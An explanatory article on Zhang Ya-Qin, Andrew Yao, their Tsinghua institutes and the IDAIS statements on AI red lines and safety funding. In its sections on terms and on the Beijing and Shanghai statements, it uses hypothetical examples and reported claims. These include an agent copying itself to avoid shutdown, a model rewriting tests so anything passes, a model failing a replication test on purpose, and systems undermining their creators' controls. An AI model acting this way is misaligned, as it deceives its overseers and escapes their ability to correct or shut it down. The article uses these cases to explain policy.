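# Zhang Ya-Qin, Andrew Yao and AI safety research at Tsinghua University

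## Who are Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao, and what do they run?

Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Chi-Chih Yao are computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang spent two decades as an executive at Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu, then founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Yao is a theorist who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and its College of AI, as well as the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

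Both men have signed international statements warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Scientists draft these statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that the two men launched in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, like Yao a Turing laureate, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Signing a statement takes little effort, but a scientist who runs an institute can also hire people to work on the problem, so it is fair to ask whether these two have done so.

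### Zhang Ya-Qin and AIR

Zhang became known as a scientist for his work in digital video. His official biography, Tsinghua AIR's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, credits him with more than 500 papers and 60 US patents. But he has spent most of his career in management. In 16 years at Microsoft, he ran Microsoft Research Asia, chaired Microsoft China and became a corporate vice president. He was president of Baidu from September 2014 to October 2019. Tsinghua AIIG's *Ya-Qin Zhang* lists autonomous driving and cloud computing among his responsibilities there. AIIG is the university's institute for international AI governance, and Zhang is an academic member. He also chairs the alliance around Apollo, an open platform for self-driving cars with over 200 partners, and sits on the boards of four public companies.

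Zhang founded AIR in 2020. According to Tsinghua AIR's *About AIR*, its purpose is to "fuel the industrial upgrade" with AI, with the university and companies as "double engines" of innovation. The first recruits suited that purpose. An early Tsinghua AIR newsletter introduced senior researchers from ByteDance, Alibaba and the appliance maker Haier, and five of Zhang's colleagues on the list had worked in Microsoft's research laboratories. AIR's mission statement doesn't mention safety, and any safety research there has had to develop alongside the work of moving AI into products.

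Liu Yang replaced Zhang as dean of the institute in 2025, after five years as executive dean, according to Tsinghua AIR's *About Dean*. The World Economic Forum's *Ya-Qin Zhang* still lists Zhang as dean. The handover must have come after 9 June 2025, when Tsinghua AIR still called Zhang its dean in *Congratulations! AIR Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Awarded the China Friendship Award* (2025), which announced that he had received the Chinese government's highest honour for foreign experts. Liu works on natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), AI for healthcare and AI for science. A different Yang Liu, formerly of the bank WeBank, was an associate professor at AIR from 2021 to 2025 and also appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team*.

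Zhang's title is now "founding dean", but he remains active at Tsinghua AIR. The institute reported in its newsletter for the second half of 2025 that he received the British science minister, Patrick Vallance, opened a research day with the drug company AstraZeneca and attended a budget meeting of AIR's innovation centre in Wuxi as its director. He is still a chair professor and supervises doctoral students. Liu now decides what AIR hires for at least as much as Zhang does.

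### Andrew Yao and his students

Yao, whose Chinese name is Yao Qizhi (姚期智), was born in Shanghai in 1946 and earned a doctorate in physics at Harvard, then a second in computer science at the University of Illinois, according to the Kyoto Prize's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. He taught at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and at Princeton from 1986 to 2004.

Yao's Turing Award, for the year 2000, recognised his work on the theory of computation. Tsinghua University singles out his work on communication complexity and pseudorandomness, both of which modern cryptography relies on. Communication complexity is the study of how much information two parties must exchange to answer a question about a set of data when each holds half of it. Pseudorandomness is the study of number sequences that a simple procedure generates but that no efficient program can distinguish from random ones. Yao's 1982 paper on "secure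 computations" also opened a line of research whose standard example is two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have.

Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. A year later he started an undergraduate programme in computer science for a small number of exceptional students. The students nicknamed it the "Yao Class", according to *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, a profile by Hong Kong's academy of sciences (ASHK). The university now uses the name too. Yao later added an AI programme and, in May 2021, one in quantum information, according to *University takes quantum leap in talent* (2021), an article by the Shanghai news outlet SHINE.

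Much of Yao's influence comes from teaching these classes. The South China Morning Post's *China's AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad* credits the class with shaping some of the country's biggest AI start-ups and informing government policy. The Wire China (2026) describes Tsinghua as a whole as one of the main drivers of China's boom in AI talent. If Yao persuades even a few such students that loss of control is a good problem to work on, the effect could outlast that of any statement. The same classes also supply graduates to the companies racing to build stronger systems.

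Yao's own recent work leans towards AI capabilities. The curriculum vitae in Tsinghua IIIS's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists ten recent publications, of which six concern mathematics or reasoning in language models and two concern risks. One of those two is "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", which he published in *Science* in 2024 with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The other describes a system that helps defend against bioweapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA while keeping the orders private, a natural problem for a cryptographer.

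### Yao's three institutions

IIIS, which includes the Yao Class, is the oldest. Tsinghua established it on 30 December 2010 with Yao as its first dean, according to *IIIS and CQI Inaugurated at Tsinghua University*, an announcement from the university's quantum information centre (CQI), though the institute itself gives the year as 2011. It began with theoretical computer science and quantum information, and later added AI. Tsinghua IIIS's *Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences* gives its purpose as training world-class talent. By January 2024 the institute counted over 600 undergraduates, 167 doctoral graduates and more than 60 alumni teaching at leading universities abroad.

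Tsinghua created the College of AI in April 2024 to pursue breakthroughs in the foundations of AI and train specialists, with the larger goal of China's self-reliance in science and technology. The College's *College of AI, Tsinghua University* sets out two directions. "AI core" covers theory, algorithms, robots and new kinds of computer, while "AI+" covers the use of AI in other fields, including medicine, vehicles, energy and "AI security governance". A separate list of future research includes "AI safety theory". Of the four institutions, only the College explicitly mentions AI safety in its stated aims, and it does so briefly.

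The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute carries Yao's given name (期智). It is outside Tsinghua and is one of the "new-type" research organisations that Shanghai's science and technology commission, STCSM, registers and assesses. The commission lists the institute's fields as privacy computing, autonomous driving, computer architecture and healthcare, and its partners as Huawei, Tencent, China Telecom and the carmaker Li Auto. Privacy computing, which lets organisations compute on data they aren't allowed to see, grew out of Yao's millionaires' problem. The institute also trains doctoral students with four Shanghai universities and has some part in the safety dialogues. The institute says Hinton came to Shanghai in July 2025 at Yao's invitation, for the fourth IDAIS meeting and the city's World AI Conference.

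### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term excludes a program that only reads X-rays, even if it does so better than any doctor, and a chatbot that led the field three years ago. According to a statement that Zhang, Yao and others signed in London in April 2026, frontier systems already complete in hours coding work that would take teams of experts weeks. Tsinghua AIR published the statement in Chinese and English as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

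Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, in an attack or a crime. If a gang uses a model to find a hole in a hospital's network and shuts the hospital down, the model has worked as its user wished. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system that acts against their intentions. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to keep a website running. Without being told to, the agent copies itself to an outside server because a shutdown would interrupt the job, and the staff cannot find the copies. The difference matters for research because a defence against misuse may do nothing about loss of control. For example, identity checks would keep out the gang but wouldn't stop the agent, because the company running it would pass them.

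Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. For example, a model asked to make a faulty program pass its tests may repair the program, as the programmer intended, or it may rewrite the tests so that anything passes.

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. To measure an ability, researchers can give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well each group plans a laboratory procedure. The London signatories rely on controlled virology studies of this kind. To examine behaviour, researchers can give a model an easy way to switch off its own monitoring and watch whether it does. Technical safety research includes alignment, evaluation, interpretability (the study of what a model's internal calculations represent) and the building of safeguards such as filters against dangerous requests,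 but not policy work or public statements.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

English separates safety, which is mostly about accidents and unintended harm, from security, which is about attackers. Chinese uses *anquan* (安全) for both. In the bilingual London statement, Tsinghua AIR uses *anquan* in the name of the dialogues on AI safety, in "national security" and in "cybersecurity". The clearest example is *shengwu anquan* (生物安全), literally "biological *anquan*". In one passage the English is "biosafety", the rules that stop germs from leaking out of a laboratory. A few lines later it is "biosecurity", in a passage about defence against biological attack.

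Chinese readers can usually tell from context which sense of *anquan* is meant, but names and budgets provide little context. A Chinese centre for "AI *anquan*" may filter banned or offensive text from chatbot output, protect models and data from hackers, or study how people could lose control of an AI system. The word covers all three, and a centre can do more than one. The College of AI's "AI security governance" and "AI safety theory" probably both translate *anquan*, and the choice of English word may owe more to the translator than to any difference in the research. The number of Chinese "AI safety" centres is therefore a poor measure of work on loss of control, and one has to look at the projects and papers instead.

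### Five signs of funded research

How would one tell that a signatory's worry had become research that someone pays for? Five signs are worth looking for:

- A named programme, meaning a laboratory, centre or project with safety as its declared purpose and a person in charge. An entry in a list of future directions is not yet a programme.
- People hired for it. A post or a doctoral place that exists for safety work counts for more than a professor's occasional paper on the subject.
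- Money or computing power, such as a grant, a budget line or time on a large cluster of chips. Without computing power, researchers can study small models but will struggle to run demanding experiments on models near the frontier.
- Papers on loss-of-control questions, for instance whether a model deceives the people who oversee it or resists being shut down. Because of *anquan*, this sign needs the most care: a fine record in privacy or content filtering does not meet it.
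- Use of the results by developers or evaluators. A company might train its next model with the method, or a testing body might run the evaluation before a release.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A university can name a programme quickly, while the last sign depends on outsiders who have nothing to gain from flattering it. One sign can also appear without the others. A few determined students may write good papers on loss of control without a programme or budget, which would be real research but weak evidence of institutional commitment. Meetings, even distinguished ones, satisfy none of the five. Tsinghua IIIS reported that in March 2026 a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, held a seminar on AI safety with Yao and others at the College of AI. The seminar is evidence of interest and might lead to a project.

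## What have they signed, and what do the statements ask for?

Scientists at the IDAIS meetings have issued five joint statements, named after Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Yao signed all five, and Zhang almost certainly did too. Loss of control is a main subject of the first four. In London, in April 2026, the signatories wrote mostly about misuse and mentioned loss of control once, as a future risk.

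In Oxford and Beijing they also asked developers and governments to spend one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety research. They didn't say what would count as safety research either time, so a company could meet the request in full without doing anything about loss of control.

### How the dialogues work

The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded, supports the dialogues. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation that helped hold the first meeting, and the Forum was still one of its projects in September 2024. The Forum works with different partners in each city, and in Shanghai these included Yao's Qi Zhi Institute.

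A meeting lasts two to four days and has a few dozen participants at most. Computer scientists and policy experts discuss a theme and agree on a text. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai they then presented it to officials, company heads or other policymakers. Participants don't have to sign, and Tsinghua AIR reported that only some of them signed the first statement. The whole group agrees on the wording, so one can't tell which lines Yao or Zhang contributed, only that they were willing to put their names to all of it.

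### Oxford, October 2023

Zhang, Yao, Bengio and Russell convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. The meeting's statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists Yao and Zhang among the 19 signatories. CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, is Russell's research group at Berkeley.

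The signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", and they believed AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They also warned that even aligned systems could destabilise existing institutions or strip them of power.

They asked governments to require registration of every model above a certain level of ability, including copies and variants of open-source models, which anyone may download and change. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI accidents and require outside audits of frontier developers. Developers would have to share their risk assessments with the authorities and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Requiring predictions is clever, because a developer that keeps getting them wrong evidently doesn't understand its own model.

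The signatories also wanted "red lines", meaning limits that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their systems would stay within the limits. But the signatories didn't yet say what the limits should be, and they didn't explain how anyone could shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

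They wanted leading developers to promise to put at least "one third of their AI R&D" spending into safety. They also wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

Other scientists asked for the same share that month. In *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, Mukherjee (2023) reported an open letter in which top AI researchers asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI R&D funding on safety and ethical use. A later version of that letter became "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", the *Science* paper that Yao co-wrote. Its 25 authors published it on 20 May 2024, the day before the next AI summit opened in Seoul. According to the University of Oxford (2024), they complained that too little had happened in the six months since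 world leaders pledged at Bletchley to govern AI responsibly.

### The Beijing red lines

The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, started the second dialogue, which took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. Bengio chaired it with Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's founding chairman. Zhang Ya-Qin took part, and Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) names him in its title as a signatory. Yao also signed, as did people from the industry the signatories wanted regulated, including Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research.

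This time the scientists drew the lines themselves. There are five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the signatories meant to add more at later meetings:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
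- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Help with weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
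- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to cross any of the other lines, or its likelihood of doing so.

Replication, power seeking and deception are loss-of-control risks, while help with weapons is a misuse risk. A cyberattack could be either, depending on whether a person ordered it.

The ban on deception protects the other four lines. If a model recognises that a regulator is testing whether it can copy itself, and fails on purpose, the result is falsely reassuring, and the regulator can't trust any other test of that model either. A model that lies to a customer about a refund doesn't break the ban, because the lie has nothing to do with the other four lines.

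Most of the lines limit what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. This makes them strict, since an agent that can copy itself to a new server without help has already crossed one, even if it has never tried to outside a test. Limits on ability are also easier to check, because an evaluator can set the task, whereas nobody can watch everything a system does after its release. The line on power seeking limits conduct instead, and the signatories didn't define "unduly". An agent that obtains extra computing time to finish a job has gained a little power, and somebody would have to decide how much is too much. "Substantially" and "consistently" require similar judgments.

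To enforce the lines, governments would register large training runs as well as models. A country would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a global standard. Developers would carry the burden of proof, which they could meet with thorough tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". The signatories also repeated their request for funding, this time asking developers and government funders to invest "at least one third of their AI R&D ...".

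On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That is the organisers' impression of a private meeting, where officials can express enthusiasm without committing to much.

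### Venice and the problem of enforcement

The four scientists who founded the dialogues convened the third in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. The Safe AI Forum held it with the Berggruen Institute, and the participants worked on how to enforce the Beijing lines. They wrote that "loss of human control or malicious use" of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and admitted that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) gives the full statement in both languages. The statement makes three proposals, on emergency preparedness, safety assurance and independent research.

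Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI accidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. Its members would agree on a minimum set of precautions. Developers would register their models and report incidents, and there would be contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs fixed in advance that trigger a planned response. Countries could put pressure on one another by granting market access only to those that complied. The signatories wanted these arrangements regardless of when advanced AI might arrive, which was sensible because expert forecasts ranged from "imminently" to some decades away.

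To assure safety, a developer would regularly test a model's abilities against early-warning thresholds, which show when the model is getting close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited further testing. If the model exceeded them, the developer would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. Governments could also require that independent experts approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. Monitoring would continue after the release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

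The signatories asked for a safety case rather than just more tests because, they said, testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Engineers likewise calculate what load a bridge can bear instead of declaring it safe because ten lorries have crossed it. The equivalent calculation for advanced AI would need the science that the signatories said was missing, so their second proposal depends heavily on their third.

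The third proposal was a series of international funds for independent research on safety and verification, which means checking that a developer, or another country, has done what it says. A government has little reason to trust a rival's word that its developers obey the rules if it can't check, and no government will let a rival inspect its best models freely. The signatories therefore wanted methods that would confirm a claim without exposing the secrets behind it, a task similar to that of Yao's two millionaires. These methods might use special mechanisms on AI chips.

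In the official text, these funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI R&D, which could mean 5% or 40%. The Chinese version is just as vague, and so is the copy in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). But in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels printed a version with a target of "a third of AI research and development". Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, and may have worked from a draft. If so, the group considered the Oxford figure again and dropped it.

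The Venice request is stronger than its predecessors in one way, because its funds would direct at least some safety money to people who don't answer to a developer. A developer that follows the Oxford statement can spend all its safety money on its own staff and choose which questions they study.

Futurism's *Loss of human control or malicious use of these AI systems* found the statement detailed about remedies but vague about the risks and how they might arise. That criticism is fair, because the signatories give the dangers a few sentences, and readers have to go back to the Beijing red lines for anything more specific.

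### Shanghai: systems that undermine control

The fourth statement, from the meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025, dealt with deception by AI systems and the possibility that such systems could escape human control. The Safe AI Forum held the meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Qi Zhi Institute, so Yao was a host as well as a signatory.

The signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The Oxford statement had described loss of control as a risk from future systems. By July 2025, sixteen months after the Beijing meeting had made deception a red line, the scientists believed that existing systems were showing early forms of loss of control. In its *Special Edition*, Concordia AI called the quoted sentence the main change from earlier statements and found much of the rest familiar. Concordia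 AI follows AI safety in China, and its chief executive also signed.

The claim that a system has a "propensity" to undermine its creators' controls is bolder than the claim that it can. A single good example can show the ability, but showing a propensity requires knowing how often the system would do so when nobody has set up the situation to provoke it. The signatories supported the sentence with several examples and case studies, which are better evidence of the ability than of the propensity.

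They asked that developers be required to evaluate advanced models rigorously, let experts attack them in search of weaknesses ("red-teaming"), and monitor them before and after release. They also asked countries to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. Finally, they called for investment in systems that are "safe by design", with safety built in from the start rather than added to a finished product. The summaries by the organisers and by Concordia AI give no figure for this investment.

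The new red lines also seem to differ in kind from Beijing's. The organisers describe them as covering actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI calls them "behavioral". That would be a retreat from limits on what a system is *able* to do. The retreat may be realistic, since any model good enough at programming will probably be able to copy itself. It also makes compliance harder to check, because a regulator would have to know how a system behaves when it isn't being tested.

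The signatories certainly concentrate most on loss of control in the Shanghai statement, but three of the five lines in the Beijing statement already dealt with it. In the Chinese press, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (古, 2025) therefore drew too sharp a contrast between the Beijing statement's emphasis on preventing abuse of the technology and the Shanghai statement's focus on alignment and control. Two scientists from Yao's institutes, He Tianxing and Xu Wei, also signed the Shanghai statement, and He Tianxing had already signed in Venice.

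### London: cyberattacks first

The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS names Yao and Zhang among the signatories.

This time the scientists predicted that within a year, people or groups with very few resources and no government backing would be able to mount some kinds of cyberattack that once required a state. They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had started too late. They expected biological misuse to develop in the same way, but more slowly.

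The signatories asked governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to build their own capacity to evaluate frontier models. They also asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber ability above which a model must be tested, and if necessary delayed, before its wider release. They wanted a legal agreement on this because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, so that defenders could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants access to the most dangerous abilities.

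Identity checks don't work for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run in private. The signatories suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from these models' training data, but conceded that this would only slow the spread of that knowledge. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the subject of one of Yao's recent papers.

Loss of control comes up only near the end, where the signatories wrote that events in cyberspace should serve as a warning about biology and about later risks, "including loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems". They argue that societies have let one danger arrive before preparing for it and will do so again. The argument is reasonable, and scientists who expect serious attacks within a year have good cause to write about those first. But this focus affects what their proposals would accomplish.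 Evaluations before release and the power to delay a release would also help against loss of control, while identity checks, data filters and DNA screening defend only against misuse.

The signatories call on governments to "fund sustained safety research" to strengthen safeguards against biological misuse, but they do not include the request for one third. They also want public money to go into more resilient software and defences against disease. Their figures for what is at stake are imprecise. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation that Tsinghua AIR published has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

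### The signatures side by side

| Statement | Yao | Zhang | Main dangers | Request for research money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Signed | Signed | Misuse now, loss of control later | One third of AI R&D, from developers and governments |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Both, with five red lines | At least one third of AI R&D budgets, from developers and governments |
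| Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Signed, though one list omits him | Both | Global funds that grow to "a significant fraction" of AI R&D |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | On the organisers' list | Deception and loss of control | Investment in safe-by-design AI |
| London, April 2026 | Signed | Signed | Cyber and biological misuse | Sustained government funding for safeguards |

There are small doubts about whether Zhang signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. In a copy of the organisers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, his name appears under Oxford, Beijing and Shanghai but not under Venice. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a Venice signatory. The omission looks like a mistake, since he was one of the meeting's conveners and his own institute published the statement with his name in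 the headline. The organisers' list is the only evidence that he signed the Shanghai statement. Concordia AI names Yao but not Zhang, though its list is openly incomplete.

### A third of what?

If a developer with an AI R&D budget of 100 million yuan spent a third of it on safety, safety would get 33.3 million yuan. That would leave 66.7 million for making systems more capable, or two yuan for every yuan spent on safety.

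"A third" could also mean a third of what the developer spends on capabilities. With a budget of 100 million yuan, capabilities would then get 75 million and safety 25 million, a quarter of the total. Safety would get 8.3 million yuan less than if "a third" meant a third of the whole budget, and this difference grows in proportion to the budget.

The larger sum is the correct one. The signatories asked for a third "of their AI R&D" in Oxford and a third "of their AI R&D budget" in Beijing, and because safety research is part of AI R&D, the third applies to the total. A government agency with 100 million yuan for AI research would likewise be asked to spend 33.3 million on safety. Either sum is ambitious compared with a proposal made by a speaker at Concordia AI's own forum during the World AI Conference. Concordia AI reported that the speaker proposed 10% of AI R&D for safety and security,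 which would be 10 million yuan.

### What counts as safety?

Calculating the spending is of little use without deciding what counts towards it, and the Oxford and Beijing signatories gave almost no guidance on that. The Chinese text of the Oxford statement says developers should spend the money on research into AI *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Even Tsinghua AIR called the Beijing meeting a dialogue on "AI security" in its English report.

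The developer with 100 million yuan might already spend 15 million on filtering banned content from its chatbot and 10 million on research into protecting its data from hackers. It could reasonably count all 25 million as *anquan* spending, in which case it needs to spend only another 8.3 million. It could also reasonably count only work on loss of control, in which case it still needs to spend the full 33.3 million.

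The English wording also leaves it unclear what counts toward the one-third share. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully is alignment work, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably record the cost as either safety research or product development. The Oxford signatories included governance research in the share for governments, so an agency could meet it partly with law and policy studies, which are not technical safety research. In the open letter of the same month, the money was for "ethical use" as well as safety.

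The Oxford and Beijing signatories also set no deadline, named nobody to check the accounts, and did not say whether computing time counts as spending. They could have tied the money to the red lines by counting only research that helps to prevent a system from crossing one or to detect that it has. That rule would have excluded most content filtering and kept the work on replication, power seeking and deception. The Venice signatories came closest to a definition by specifying that the funds should pay for foundational safety research and verification methods.

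### Can statements that bind nobody matter?

None of these texts has legal force. Zhang Peng and Li Hang could sign in Beijing without committing Zhipu or ByteDance to spend any money, and the officials who heard about the red lines were not obliged to act on them. A sceptic will conclude that the statements do little more than give their signatories good publicity.

According to CHAI, the Oxford meeting was meant to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and lay the foundations for further cooperation. The organisers never claimed to be making binding rules. Judged by those aims, a text succeeds if officials in rival countries find that their own leading scientists already agree on what the dangers are. In FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang called the IDAIS statements "a critical and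 credible source of references for many governments", China's included. But he is a founder of the dialogues, and he didn't name a law or policy that drew on the statements.

Gardels cites the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. In 1955 Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons, and about thirty of them met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years later. These scientists also had no power to bind anyone, but the conferences that followed influenced several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

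The comparison with Pugwash gives some reason for patience, since governments didn't sign the test ban until 1963. It is also flattering, because people remember Pugwash for its successes and have forgotten most other scientists' appeals. The two cases also differ in who controls the technology. Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, which could give them up by treaty, while much of frontier AI is built by private companies that compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals.

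The requests for money are easier to judge than the hopes for diplomacy, because research can be funded without a treaty. They are addressed to developers and governments, and universities appear only as recipients, so Yao and Zhang were asking for money that could go to institutes like their own. That is no reason to doubt their sincerity, as academics can hardly do expensive research without funds. But a director usually has some say over new posts and doctoral places, and each man was free to propose on his own that a third of those go to safety.

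## What do they say themselves about losing control of AI?

Zhang has warned about losing control of AI in speeches and articles since 2024. He wants companies and research institutes to spend at least 10% of what they invest in large AI models on studying the risks. Yao has said less in public, and worries mainly that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. Both still expect enormous benefits from AI.

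### Zhang: text, machines, bodies

Though Zhang heads an institute that exists to bring AI into industry, he said in May 2023 that nations should put AI safety and responsibility above all technical and industrial advances, according to CGTN's *AI safety and responsibility above all else* (2023).

In his later warnings, he describes AI spreading from information (text and images) to the physical world (cars, robots, power grids) and then to biology (brain implants, new drugs). At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, he said the risk was still manageable but would grow quickly as AI spread in this way, Yicai Global reported. An error by AI in a car, unlike one in a chatbot, may directly cause a crash. He expected further risk once economic, financial and military systems depended on AI.

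Zhang uses the same scheme to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024), or "Some Views on the Development of AI", he expected AGI within 15 to 20 years, with AI matching people at handling information within five years, in the physical world within ten and in biology within twenty. Some of his dates have been too early. He expected driverless cars to have their "ChatGPT moment" in 2025, but by late 2025 he was predicting a similar breakthrough for 2030.

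On 5 July 2024, at a forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zhang named four concerns: loss of control, misuse, the problems of embodied AI (AI in robots, vehicles and other machines) and the danger AGI could pose to humanity's existence. Concordia AI, which held the forum, published only a short summary of the speech. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Zhang and Yao wrote with others and published in May 2024, lists "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" among the risks in its abstract.

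Zhang was most specific in *抓住人工智能大机遇*, a 2025 editorial for a Chinese science journal. He wrote that models increasingly deceive people, escape their constraints and resist human oversight, and that these problems stand out most when a new version appears. He thought the spread of AI agents could set off chain reactions that nobody had predicted. He also raised the risk that people would use AI for chemical, biological or nuclear attacks from "low" to "medium". He gave no examples and didn't say whose scale he was using.

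In the same editorial, Zhang wrote that the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every seven months. At that rate, an agent that can work alone for an hour could work alone for almost eleven hours two years later, and its owner would have far more to check. But the editorial's title means "Seize the Great Opportunity of AI", and only one of its five numbered parts is about risk. In the other four, Zhang discussed falling costs, robots and the prospects of Chinese companies.

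By June 2026, Zhang was dividing the risks into technical malfunction, misuse and social disruption (Ge 2026, *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says*). Loss of control was no longer a separate category. Malfunction comes close, since his example was agents or robots that gain access to nuclear power stations and grids and then fail catastrophically. But a malfunction is only a loss of control if the staff can't correct the system or shut it down. The interview was largely about how Chinese companies should expand abroad, which may explain the milder vocabulary.

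### Five proposals

Zhang's "Some Views" ends with five proposals, and he gave much the same list at the July forum.

He would first sort models into tiers and limit how people use them, with strict standards in medicine, driving and other risky fields. He would also evaluate frontier models for performance, safety and reliability. He names accuracy, speed, resource use and privacy protection as measures. These are mostly things a customer would ask about, and he doesn't include tests for deception or self-copying.

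The second proposal is that someone should always be responsible for an AI system. Companies would label AI-generated content as they label advertisements, and every robot would belong to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. In March 2026, at the Boao Forum for Asia, Zhang said the same of all AI agents, according to GMT8 Press' *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). Such a rule would give owners a reason to keep control of their agents. It would help less after they lost control, because a register can identify the owner of an agent that has copied itself to a stranger's server but can't bring the agent back. Zhang also expects about 80% of the industry to be open source, and anyone who downloads an open model can run an agent without registering it.

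His third proposal is the 10% for risk research. The fourth is to set red lines. He repeated two of the five from Beijing almost word for word, on unapproved self-copying or self-improvement and on power seeking. But earlier in the same document, Zhang's directions for development include agents that write code, plan their own tasks and achieve a high degree of "self-iteration, upgrading and optimisation". The two passages are compatible if a person approves and helps with each improvement. Zhang doesn't say how that would work, and it would be difficult with an agent that revises its own code hundreds of times a day.

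Finally, he wants international cooperation through joint laboratories, common technical standards and a mechanism for coordinating on privacy and safety.

### Ten per cent or a third?

Zhang and the other scientists in Beijing had asked for at least a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. Two weeks later, at the China Development Forum, he asked AI developers for 10%. His written version says "10%+", which is technically consistent with a third. He may have thought that companies would be more likely to agree to a smaller share. At the July forum, Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, still supported a third.

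Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, said that month that only 1% of the world's resources went to alignment or safety, according to *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024). If he was roughly right, even the 10% Zhang was asking for would be a tenfold increase.

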